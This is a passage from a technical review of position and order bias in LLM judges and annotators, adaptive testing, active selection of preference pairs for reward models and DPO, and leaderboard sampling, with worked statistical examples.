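Language models often change their verdicts when the two texts they are comparing swap places. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges had an average error rate of 31.4% after a swap, and the best had 24.4%. The problem can be worse with long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. These rates are not directly comparable because the studies treat ties differently.

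The direction and strength of the bias vary. The *PRIMEAPE* judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 favoured the second text. Among 908 comparisons in which order affected its verdict, it chose the second text both times in 794 and the first text both times in only one. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models favoured the last answer on questions of preference but were much less affected on questions of fact.

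Some judges look nearly unbiased. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. However, a judge with a rate near 50% could still give unstable verdicts, favouring the first option in some pairs and the second in others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs of model judging in which each pair appeared in both orders. Order decided the verdict for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

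Repeating a question with the options in the same order doesn't reveal position effects. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a judge of edited videos gave the same answer 83% to 87% of the time when the order stayed the same, but swapping the videos changed the results greatly.

A judge might also be responding to the label "A" rather than to the first position. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) separates the two by swapping positions and labels independently. Let $p_0$ be the probability of choosing a text that comes first and has the label A. Let $p_L$ be the probability after swapping the labels, $p_P$ after swapping the positions, and $p_{LP}$ after swapping both. The effect of coming first is then

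$$d_{\text{first}} = \frac{p_0 + p_L - p_P - p_{LP}}{2}$$

If the four probabilities are 60%, 56%, 48% and 44%, coming first adds 12 percentage points and the label A adds 4.

Position bias may also affect conjoint surveys that use language models as respondents. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, had GPT-5.1 imitate 200 Reddit users and choose between computer monitors. Each monitor was paired with one that had the opposite level of every feature. The fitted model has an intercept of 0.795. Without position bias, the intercept should be about 0.28 if the analysis codes feature levels as 0 and 1, or zero if it codes them as −1 and 1. Assuming the monitors kept the same order throughout, GPT-5.1 seems to have favoured the first monitor by 0.5 to 0.8 logits. Xuan and colleagues do not report swapping the order, which would have tested this.

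### What swapping the options fixes

A researcher can randomise the order of two options by flipping a coin for each question, or counterbalance it by showing each option first equally often. Both methods stop position from systematically favouring either option, but randomising can leave an imbalance in small samples. If ten annotators each judge a pair in random order, there is a 34% chance that one of the options comes first at least seven times.

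Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes a position bias $b$ for each judge:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + ab$$

Here $a$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. The table shows the effect of a first-slot advantage of 0.3 logits.

| Chance of choosing A without bias | A comes first | A comes second | Average of both orders |
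|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 67% | 73% | 60% | 66% |
| 90% | 92% | 87% | 90% |

Averaging the two orders removes nearly all of this bias, but it works less well when the bias is strong. Suppose $b$ is 2, and A is one logit better than B, which is one logit better than C. Without the bias, A would beat B 73% of the time, but the average over both orders is 61%, a gap of only 0.45 logits. The same is true of B and C. The averaged gap between A and C is 1.05 logits, more than the sum of the other two, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three averages exactly. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate $b$ along with the scores instead of averaging the verdicts.

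Neither method recovers the information lost to the bias. If two outputs are equally good and $b$ is 0.3, a comparison yields 2% less information than it would from an unbiased judge. If $b$ is 2, it yields 58% less, so the developer needs about 2.4 times as many comparisons for the same precision. This is one reason removing position bias may not make a judge much better. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges picked a score from a list. Balancing the order of the possible scores detectably improved the judges' agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases and never detectably reduced it.

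Estimating $b$ also requires some variation in the order. If a developer always puts the new model's output first and the old model's second, a higher win rate could mean that the new model is better or that judges prefer the first slot. Collecting more comparisons in the same order would not show which is true. Cai and colleagues tested a design with five order-sensitive judges in which they swapped the order of only 5% of the comparisons. The statistical model with a position term still predicted people's preferences about as well as before, while one that ignored order and pooled the judges did much worse.

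### Close pairs are the most vulnerable

An advantage of 0.3 logits can reverse the usual verdict only if the two outputs are less than 0.3 logits apart. With the standard deviation of 1.9 that Bramley considered realistic for essays, about 9% of random pairs are that close. An adaptive rule that favors evenly matched pairs would select such close pairs much more often.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured the effect of how close the two items in a pair are. They showed six language models pairs of school texts in both orders, asked which text was easier to understand, and compared the answers with teachers' rankings. The middle columns show how often each model chose the same text in both orders.

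| Judge | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on nearly all the close pairs, yet it ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Brocai and Becker conclude that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking, because it mostly affects texts that belong next to each other. In both their datasets, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking accuracy much better than consistency on close pairs did.

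This is less reassuring for adaptive designs, which use fewer distant pairs. Brocai and Becker also acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the aim is to rank models of similar quality. A developer cannot measure a judge's bias once and subtract it, because the bias can vary with the type of text. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but 3% of the time on student essays.

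An adaptive system can make the bias worse if it always lists the current leader first. Suppose two outputs are equally good and one takes the lead by luck. If the first slot gives an advantage of 0.3 logits, the leader will win 57% of its later comparisons and appear to be better. The software should choose the pair first, then decide the order by a coin flip.

### How earlier questions affect later ones

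Sequence effects can be position-dependent or precedent-dependent. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on tap water quality designed to study both. Position-dependent effects come from how many questions a person has already answered, as when respondents learn the format or get tired. Precedent-dependent effects come from what those questions contained. For example, an $899 laptop may seem cheap after several at $1,500, which is a form of anchoring.

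Fatigue seems to be a fairly small problem in conjoint surveys of ordinary length. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports experiments in which online respondents answered as many as 30 questions. Satisficing, or taking mental shortcuts, increased slightly but detectably. Annotators who judge hundreds of pairs in a day may tire much more.

The content of earlier questions can have lasting effects on later answers. In *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, Day and Pinto Prades found that the order of the tasks affected people's responses to prices and to the goods on offer, and that the effects compounded over a series of choices. They therefore doubt that researchers should treat each answer as an independent observation. Questions outside the choice tasks can also affect answers. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* found that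 the order of earlier questions about attitudes to climate change substantially altered how much people would pay for climate policies.

In the seven-country survey on AI regulation, respondents considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Their preference for government over private authority was 4 percentage points stronger in the second topic and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Their preference for safety over innovation did not change significantly. Because the order was random, the overall averages did not depend on a single sequence.

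*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes a formal test for carryover from one question to the next. For example, respondents who feel they relied too much on a candidate's profession in one comparison may rely more on country of origin in the next. Developers could apply the same test to annotators if the order of at least some pairs was random. A model judge has no earlier pairs to carry over from unless the developer puts several pairs in the same prompt.

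Carryover can also happen within a single annotation task. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to rate both responses before choosing between them. The difference between the helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the final preference. The ratings and the choice presumably reflected the same opinion, but some annotators may also have chosen the response they had just rated higher to be consistent. Asking half the annotators to choose first would show how much this matters.

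Wise and Kingsbury warned that hurried answers can make late items in ability tests seem harder than they are. They add that scoring skipped items differently will not solve this, because examinees also rush the items they do answer. If a time limit is unavoidable, they recommend trying out new items early in the test.

### Early mistakes in an adaptive test

On a fixed Rasch test, a careless mistake lowers the score by the same number of points whether it comes first or last. In an adaptive test, an early mistake also makes the later items easier. The table shows two examinees who each answer four items correctly and one incorrectly. The ability estimate starts at 0 with a standard normal prior, and each item's difficulty equals the current estimate.

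| Question | Difficulty, mistake first | Estimate afterwards | Difficulty, mistake last | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

The examinee who slips first ends up with an ability estimate 0.36 lower. If both examinees have a true ability of 2, the last four items also yield 39% less information about the first examinee, because those items are too easy. A long test would eventually correct the error by giving the examinee harder items, but a short one may end before that happens.

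Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, propose weighted maximum a posteriori (WMAP) scoring, a Bayesian method that gives more weight to answers on items whose difficulty matches the examinee's ability. If an able examinee gets an easy first item wrong, that answer will count for less once the ability estimate has risen. Using the weighted estimates during the test also helps the software choose more suitable items.

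In simulations, WMAP was substantially more accurate for examinees with unusual answers, such as careless mistakes or lucky guesses. It was also more accurate for those who answered normally, and tests on real data supported the method. Gao and colleagues cite a 1982 method by Mislevy and Bock that also reduces the influence of suspicious answers and matches maximum likelihood when there are none.

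Such methods cannot identify why an answer is surprising. If an examinee makes several early mistakes and the estimate stays too low, the easy items will seem well matched and keep their weight. Starting with a few items of varied difficulty, as McMillan did in personality tests, would make the choice of later items depend less on any single answer.

### Separating fatigue from difficulty

Suppose many annotators each judge ten pairs of outputs, and the software chooses closer pairs as its estimates improve. On the first question, 90% of annotators choose the output the software predicted would win, but by the tenth, 60% do. The drop may occur because the later pairs really are closer, or because the annotators are tired and clicking at random. The adaptive answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because difficulty and fatigue increase together.

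To separate the effects of position and difficulty, the developer can include the same check pair among each annotator's ten questions, at a random position. Its difficulty never changes, so any decline in agreement must come from its position. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the better output when the check pair comes first and 65% when it comes last. Random clicking by half of the annotators would explain the drop, since half of 80% plus half of 50% is 65%. The developer can then correct the estimates for the adaptive pairs.

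| Question | Chose the expected output, adaptive pair | Chose the better output, check pair | Clicking at random | Gap in logits, ignoring fatigue | Gap in logits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 0% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 77% | 75% | 17% | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 67% | 70% | 33% | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 60% | 65% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The pairs do get closer, but fatigue makes the last gap look less than half its true size. The software could then wrongly treat the tenth pair as nearly tied and might choose more pairs like it.

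With 1,000 annotators, the check pair would get about 100 answers in each position. The 15-point difference between the first and last positions would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the developer should estimate the drop from the trend across all ten positions. Several check pairs would be better than one, because fatigue may affect some kinds of comparison more than others. Reserving some questions for randomly drawn pairs also works, since those pairs have the same average difficulty at every point in the session.

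Fatigue is even harder to see in an adaptive ability test. As examinees tire and make mistakes, the software gives them easier items, so they still get about half right. Their fatigue lowers the ability estimate instead of the success rate.

Some adaptive methods ask everyone the same questions in the same order. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) choose the questions that best predict a person's other answers. In the simplest version of their method, the best order does not depend on anyone's answers, so each question always appears in the same place. An analyst then cannot tell whether people answer a question differently because of its content or its position. Zhang and colleagues report that accounting for order effects can improve the predictions, but estimating those effects requires data in which the order varies.

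## Choosing which pairs of model outputs to label

Developers who actively select pairs run the same loop as an adaptive test, but they never run out of questions, because a language model can write thousands of new outputs in an hour, far more than annotators could compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of pairs as a problem in sequential experimental design. According to the review, nobody has fully studied how well the field's usual approximations work for deep networks.

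### One round of selection

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a typical system. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and generate several outputs for each. Their system uses 30 language models, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt.
2. Predict the reward of each output, and how uncertain that prediction is. An ensemble of small networks does this. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and the spread is the uncertainty.
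3. Score the possible pairs and choose one for each prompt.
4. Buy a label for each chosen pair. In these experiments a large language model supplied the labels.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, then take the next batch.

The system adapts between batches, so it is more like a multistage test than one that adapts after every item. Smaller batches let it adapt sooner. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and found that the best selection rules did better with small batches.

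Choosing pairs in batches also risks redundancy, a problem that a one-question-at-a-time test doesn't have. If the software takes the 50 highest-scoring pairs, many may be near copies, and the later labels will mostly repeat the earlier ones. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by updating the scores after each choice, before any label arrives, so that choosing one pair lowers the scores of similar pairs.

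### Rules for scoring pairs

Most of the rules in step 3 have a close relative in conjoint analysis or testing.

| Rule | Pairs it favours | Closest older method |
|---|---|---|
| Near-even | Predicted to split annotators equally | Utility balance in ACA, difficulty matching in tests |
| Ensemble disagreement | Versions of the reward model make different predictions | Polyhedral design |
| Expected information gain | The label should narrow the model's beliefs most | Bayesian conjoint designs |
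| D-optimal design | Fairly even, and different from one another | Efficient conjoint designs |
| Swiss tournament | The two outputs have similar records so far | Adaptive comparative judgement |
| Largest gap | One output is predicted to be much better | None (the opposite of utility balance) |

A polyhedral question compares the favourite products of two hypothetical buyers whose preferences both fit the answers so far. An ensemble can be used in a similar way, with reward models that all fit the labels so far in place of the buyers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 outputs for each prompt and chooses the pair whose predicted preference probabilities vary most across 100 versions of the reward model.

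D-optimal design extends the point about identical laptops, which split buyers evenly but reveal nothing about part-worths. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the two outputs in pair $i$, as a list of features taken from the reward model's last layer, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the first one wins. The rule chooses the batch that maximizes the determinant of

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

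Variety within the batch matters much more than exact balance. Suppose there are two features. Two perfectly even pairs that differ only in the first feature give a determinant of zero, because the batch contains no information about the second. If one pair differs only in the first feature and the other only in the second, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.063. If one of those pairs has odds of two to one instead, the determinant falls only to 0.056.

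### Ignorance and indifference

A reward model may predict an even split because it has no information about the two outputs, or because it has learned that annotators are indifferent or divided. A label helps only in the first case. The near-even rule uses only the predicted probability, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

An ensemble can. Suppose two versions of a reward model fit the existing labels equally well, and let $p_k$ be version $k$'s probability that output A wins. If $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, then

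$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{variance of } p_k + \text{average of } p_k(1-p_k)$$

The left side is what the near-even rule maximizes. The first term on the right is disagreement, which labels can resolve. The second is the unpredictability that would remain even if the developer knew which version was right. Expected information gain makes the same separation with entropy $H$, which measures the unpredictability of an answer in bits:

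$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_k)$$

Shen and colleagues trace the use of this rule in preference learning to a 2011 method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

| Pair | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Near-even score | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown winner | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
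| Partly known | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.15 bits |

The near-even rule ranks the known tie joint first, while the other two rules rank it last. If a developer labels the unknown pair and A wins, version 1 becomes nine times as probable as version 2, and the prediction for that pair rises from 50% to 82%. The prediction for the known tie would stay at 50% however many labels the developer collected, so the near-even rule could keep choosing it.

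This problem matters little in adaptive ability tests because they estimate a single number, and the uncertainty about that number is the same whichever item comes next. But a reward model's uncertainty can be low for one pair and high for another.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. Out of 16 outputs, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral."

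Neither rule distinguishes a pool of people who are indifferent from one that is divided. If half the pool wants short answers and half wants long ones, every version of the reward model will eventually give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The software will then move on to other pairs, and the developer won't learn that anyone had a strong preference. To check for this, the developer could show the same 100 people two similar pairs, each with a short and a long answer. Nearly everyone in a divided pool would choose the same length both times, compared with only about half of an indifferent pool.

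An ensemble also does not reveal gaps in knowledge that all its versions share. The versions in these systems are small networks on top of one language model. If that model's features do not distinguish a true citation from an invented one, all the versions may score the better-written answer higher with high confidence, and the software will not request a label for that pair.

Some developers want labels on close pairs because they want the reward model to get every ranking right. For this purpose, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose scoring each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap. A pair with a gap of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5 and needs no more labels, because the winner is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.1 ± 0.5 scores 0.4, so that pair takes priority despite its smaller margin of error.

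This can save many labels compared with reducing every margin equally, but most of the labels may still go to choosing between nearly equal answers, and a developer who wants a better language model may not care which of those wins. Suppose nine of ten unrelated pairs have a true gap of 1 logit and the tenth has a gap of 0.1. By Zhao and Jun's formula, the close pair needs about 80 times as many labels as each of the others, or 90% of the total. No number of labels would settle an exact tie, and Zhao and Jun's proofs assume there are none.

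### Gains for reward models

Two studies compare the rules by how well the resulting reward models rank outputs. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used existing reward models instead of annotators to label the pairs. D-optimal design gave better and more stable results than the other rules, including near-even selection.

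Zhao and Jun used the human labels already in the Anthropic data, adding 50 at a time, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Their rule predicted held-out labels better than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved more slowly, while near-even selection started slowly and caught up. This makes sense because a new model predicts almost all pairs poorly and benefits from varied ones, whereas a trained model mostly gets the close pairs wrong. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight outputs, Zhao and Jun's rule again did best overall, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

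Tournament pairing has weaker support. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose Swiss InfoGain, which uses a Swiss tournament but pairs items by $p(1-p)$, making it a near-even rule despite its name. They tested it in a simulation of 100 items, with no language model or human judges, and report that it beat a full round robin with a ninth as many comparisons. The round robin used 4,950 comparisons, and its scores correlated at about 0.96 with the true values.

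That saving is too large to be plausible. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos first give most of their methods a budget of around 550 comparisons, but later write that Swiss InfoGain needs "less than 2500" on average. The true values had a standard deviation of 200 points on the chess scale, or 1.15 logits. With 550 comparisons, each item appears in 11. Even if every pair were evenly matched, the correlation between estimated and true values would be only about 0.89, before allowing for ties. With 2,500 comparisons it could reach 0.97. The larger budget is therefore more likely to be right, which would put the saving closer to half than to eight-ninths.

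### Gains for language models

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. The best pairs to label for DPO are quite different from the best pairs for training a reward model.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model and a separate reward model on each dataset. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The first column is the language model's average over four benchmarks, and the second is the reward model's result on one benchmark. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and below 2 points in the second as noise.

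| Selection rule | Language model (DPO) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large gap, with random draws (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap, by the most optimistic estimate (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for DPO and no better than random, within the noise, for the reward model. Choosing pairs with large gaps worked much better for both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

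The last row suggests why. DeltaQwen collects no labels and assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, yet it produced the best language model. A predictable label reveals almost nothing about people's preferences, but the pair can still be a clear example of a good answer and a bad one. For DPO, the large-gap rules mostly seem to select good training examples, a goal with no equivalent in conjoint analysis or testing. They may also reduce labeling errors, because model judges are most consistent when the outputs are far apart.

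*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. It tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which the language model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. With four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the rule did not consistently improve on random pairs and was sometimes worse. Selection also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

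The rule had one benefit, which was to protect Gemma-2B's general abilities. When Oh and colleagues trained the model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged those abilities. With one judge, its average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points after training on random pairs and rose by 0.1 after training on actively chosen ones. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models, and protecting general abilities did not meaningfully raise the win rate.

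The two studies may disagree because their outputs came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues chose among 30 models of very different quality, so large gaps were easy to find. Oh and colleagues used only outputs from the model they were training, and even the largest gap between those outputs may be small.

Results also depend on the rule used to choose pairs. Lin and colleagues also used the trained model's own outputs, but chose pairs whose effect on the model would differ most from that of the pairs already labelled, which is close to optimal design. They picked 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round and got higher average rewards than with random selection across three models and two tasks. They also tested the earlier method on which Oh and colleagues based their rule, which did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2.

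Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest gain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched the results of offline training on 200,000, in which all the outputs come from the original model. Extrapolating far beyond their data, they project a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels. Their system also updates the language model continually and changes the training rule, and they don't report how much of the reduction comes from choosing the pairs.

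These studies all took their labels from reward models, language models, simulations or old datasets rather than collecting new ones from people, who can get tired, bored or strategic. Asghari and colleagues' simulated annotator also follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which people may not do. The gains could therefore shrink with human annotators, as the gains from adaptive testing did in Benton's study of real exams.

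### Using the labels for another model

A preference dataset is often used long after the model that helped choose which pairs to label has been replaced. The next model may have different weaknesses, so labels chosen to address the first model's weaknesses may be of little use to it. As a sensible minimum standard, *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) proposes that labels chosen for one model count as reusable if they are still better, on average, than randomly chosen ones for training another.

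Examples that one model selects for labeling don't always train another model better than randomly selected ones. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) was an early test of passing labels to a successor model, and later researchers cite it as evidence that such transfers are unreliable. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* with three newer language models, four text-classification tasks and three selection rules. Of 72 transfers between models, 40 beat random selection, 15 made no clear difference and 17 were worse. When the same model selected the examples and learned from them, only 2 of 36 cases were worse than random selection.

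The risk of a failed transfer depended on both the selection rule and the number of labels. Of the 17 failures, 11 occurred with the rule that chose the examples with the least certain predictions, the equivalent of near-even selection, and 2 occurred with a rule that combined uncertainty with variety. When Jelenić and colleagues ignored the first 500 of the 1,500 labels in each run, the number of failures fell from 17 to 5.

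Preference data could behave differently from text classification, and there is less evidence about it. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then gave both the same three sets of preference labels. One set was the best of the three for one version and the worst for the other. This shows that models can need different data. It doesn't show that active selection makes the problem worse, because the sets differed by topic and no active rule had chosen them. Melikidze and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The models in their table were separate from the ensemble that had selected the pairs, so the gains held in at least one transfer between models.

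### Leaderboards that choose their own pairs

Public leaderboards have fewer objects to compare than developers do, but the same reason to avoid wasting votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the original paper on the site, proposed choosing the pair of models whose next vote would most reduce the standard error. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version of the rule. If a pair already has $N$ votes and $V$ is the estimated variance for that pair, its score is

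$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{V}{N+1}}$$

If two pairs have the same $V$, one with 10 votes scores about 30 times as high as one with 100. The rule therefore favors pairs with few votes, whereas a rule based only on how evenly matched the pairs are would keep choosing the closest ones.

The active rule needed 35% fewer votes than random sampling to estimate how often each model beats each other model (4,400 instead of 6,800), but only 5% fewer to estimate the Bradley-Terry scores that determine the ranking (16,400 instead of 17,200). These figures come from simulated votes based on a model fitted to about 213,000 real votes.

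The site's current rules are less adaptive. Under the April 2026 policy of Arena, the company that now runs the site, each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which the company published under its earlier name, LMArena, says that the best models appear more often because users prefer them. Sampling is therefore still uneven, though not for the purpose of gaining information.

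*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the critique that prompted this response, objects that Bradley-Terry scores assume unbiased sampling. This matters because real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a language model's score can depend on which models it is compared with.

Arena handles this by reweighting the votes. It states in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that its scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities, and LMArena's public ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a similar correction for models with few votes. The usual method is to weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. If one pair gets 900 votes and another 100, each vote on the second pair counts nine times as much, so the two pairs have equal influence. Reweighting also adds noise, since those 1,000 votes are then only about as informative as 360 spread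 evenly.

Arena's policy requires at least one public model in every comparison, so two unreleased models are never compared directly, and weighting cannot replace the missing comparisons. Their relative scores depend entirely on their results against other models and on the Bradley-Terry model correctly predicting from those results how the two would compare.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this by choosing a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time under every sampling rule it tests. Ten models make 45 pairs, so each pair has at least a 1 in 450 chance of being chosen at every step, and no vote needs more than ten times its normal weight. Even so, some of the 90% confidence intervals in its simulations contained the true difference less than 90% of the time when sampling was uneven.

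### When labels are cheap

Active selection saves money only if the labels it avoids would have cost more than the selection itself. Suppose random selection needs 10,000 labels, active selection needs 5,000, and the extra computing costs 500 dollars. If human labels cost 2 dollars each, active selection saves 9,500 dollars overall. If labels from a model judge cost 1 cent each, it saves 50 dollars on labels but loses 450 overall. The delay also matters if each round takes 20 times as long, as it did for Oh and colleagues.

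For routine comparisons, a developer with a cheap judge should usually label more pairs, chosen at random. The main exception is DPO with outputs from models of very different quality. In that case, choosing pairs with large quality gaps can both improve the final model and save labels. A fixed rule, such as pairing a large model's output with a small model's, may work without an adaptive loop.

Collecting many cheap labels reduces random error but not a judge's systematic errors. If a judge is biased towards long answers, another 100,000 labels will only measure that bias more precisely. Active selection can make systematic errors worse if it favours close pairs, where position and other irrelevant features influence the verdict most.

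Human labels are more useful for correcting the judge. Suppose a judge picks a new model's output in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People label a random 1,000 of these and pick the new model 55% of the time, while the judge picks it 61% of the time on the same 1,000. The judge overstates the new model's win rate by 6 points on this sample, so a better estimate for all 10,000 is 54%. Active selection could make this correction more precise by sending people more of the pairs where the judge is most likely to be wrong, as long as every pair has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

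Active selection is also still attractive when labels must come from scarce experts. If a hospital's doctors can compare only 500 pairs of medical answers, choosing those pairs well is worth the extra computing. However, the starting model is least reliable when there are few labels, and Jelenić and colleagues found that passing labels to another model is also riskiest then. A rule that includes variety is therefore safer than one based on uncertainty alone.

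### Keeping a random reserve

Labels on actively selected pairs are a poor test of the reward model used to select them. The model might predict 58% of these labels correctly because the software picks difficult pairs, or 90% because it picks pairs with a large gap between the two outputs. Neither figure shows how well the model would do on ordinary pairs, but its accuracy on a random sample of pairs reserved for testing does.

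Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels and draws 1,000 of the pairs at random. If the reward model predicts 70% of those labels correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points, so the accuracy on all such pairs is probably between 67% and 73%. With only 100 random labels the standard error would be 4.6 points, and with 4,000 it would be 0.7.

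The developer can also use the reserve to check whether active selection is working. They train one reward model on 1,000 active labels and another on 1,000 separate random ones, then test both on the reserve. If exactly one model is right on 200 of the 1,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gain of 5 points would be clear but a gain of 1 point would not.

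The reserve can also reveal errors that the whole ensemble shares. Suppose it contains 300 pairs for which every version of the reward model is about 90% sure of the winner, but people choose that output only 80% of the time. The standard error is 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap reflects overconfidence rather than chance. The active rule would probably never have chosen those pairs for labeling.

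Setting aside random labels for testing only modestly reduces the value of the training data. If each active label is as useful for training as 1.5 random ones, 10,000 active labels are equivalent to 15,000 random ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are random ones reserved for testing, the other 9,000 are equivalent to 13,500 random ones, a loss of 10%. Adding the test labels to the training data after testing reduces the loss to about 3%, but the final model then needs new random labels for its own test.

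The developer should draw the reserve from the same outputs as the active pairs, before any filter removes the difficult ones. If the language model changes during training, each round needs its own random share, because pairs from the first week will not represent the model's outputs in the last week. Annotators should see the random pairs mixed in with the others, and the selection software should not use the labels on the random pairs until testing is over.

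## Adapting questions to individual users and annotators

Most preference labelling aims for one score per output that serves everybody. Market researchers also began by pooling everyone's answers, but in the 1990s they learned to estimate separate part-worths for each person from a short interview. Some developers now want to do the same for language model users. Their methods work well on simulated people, but the gains for real people have been small so far.

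### What a pooled score hides

Suppose half of a pool of annotators choose a short answer over a long one 90% of the time, and the other half choose the long one 90% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the short answer leads by 2.2 in the first group and trails by 2.2 in the second, but a single model fitted to both groups puts the gap at 0, as if everyone were indifferent. If the developer gives every user the same length, users would choose it only 50% of the time on average. A developer who knew each user's group could raise that to 90% by giving each user the length their group prefers.

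Unequal groups cause a different error. If 60% of the pool belongs to the first group, annotators choose the short answer 58% of the time overall. The fitted gap is then 0.32, a mild preference for short answers that no annotator in the pool has.

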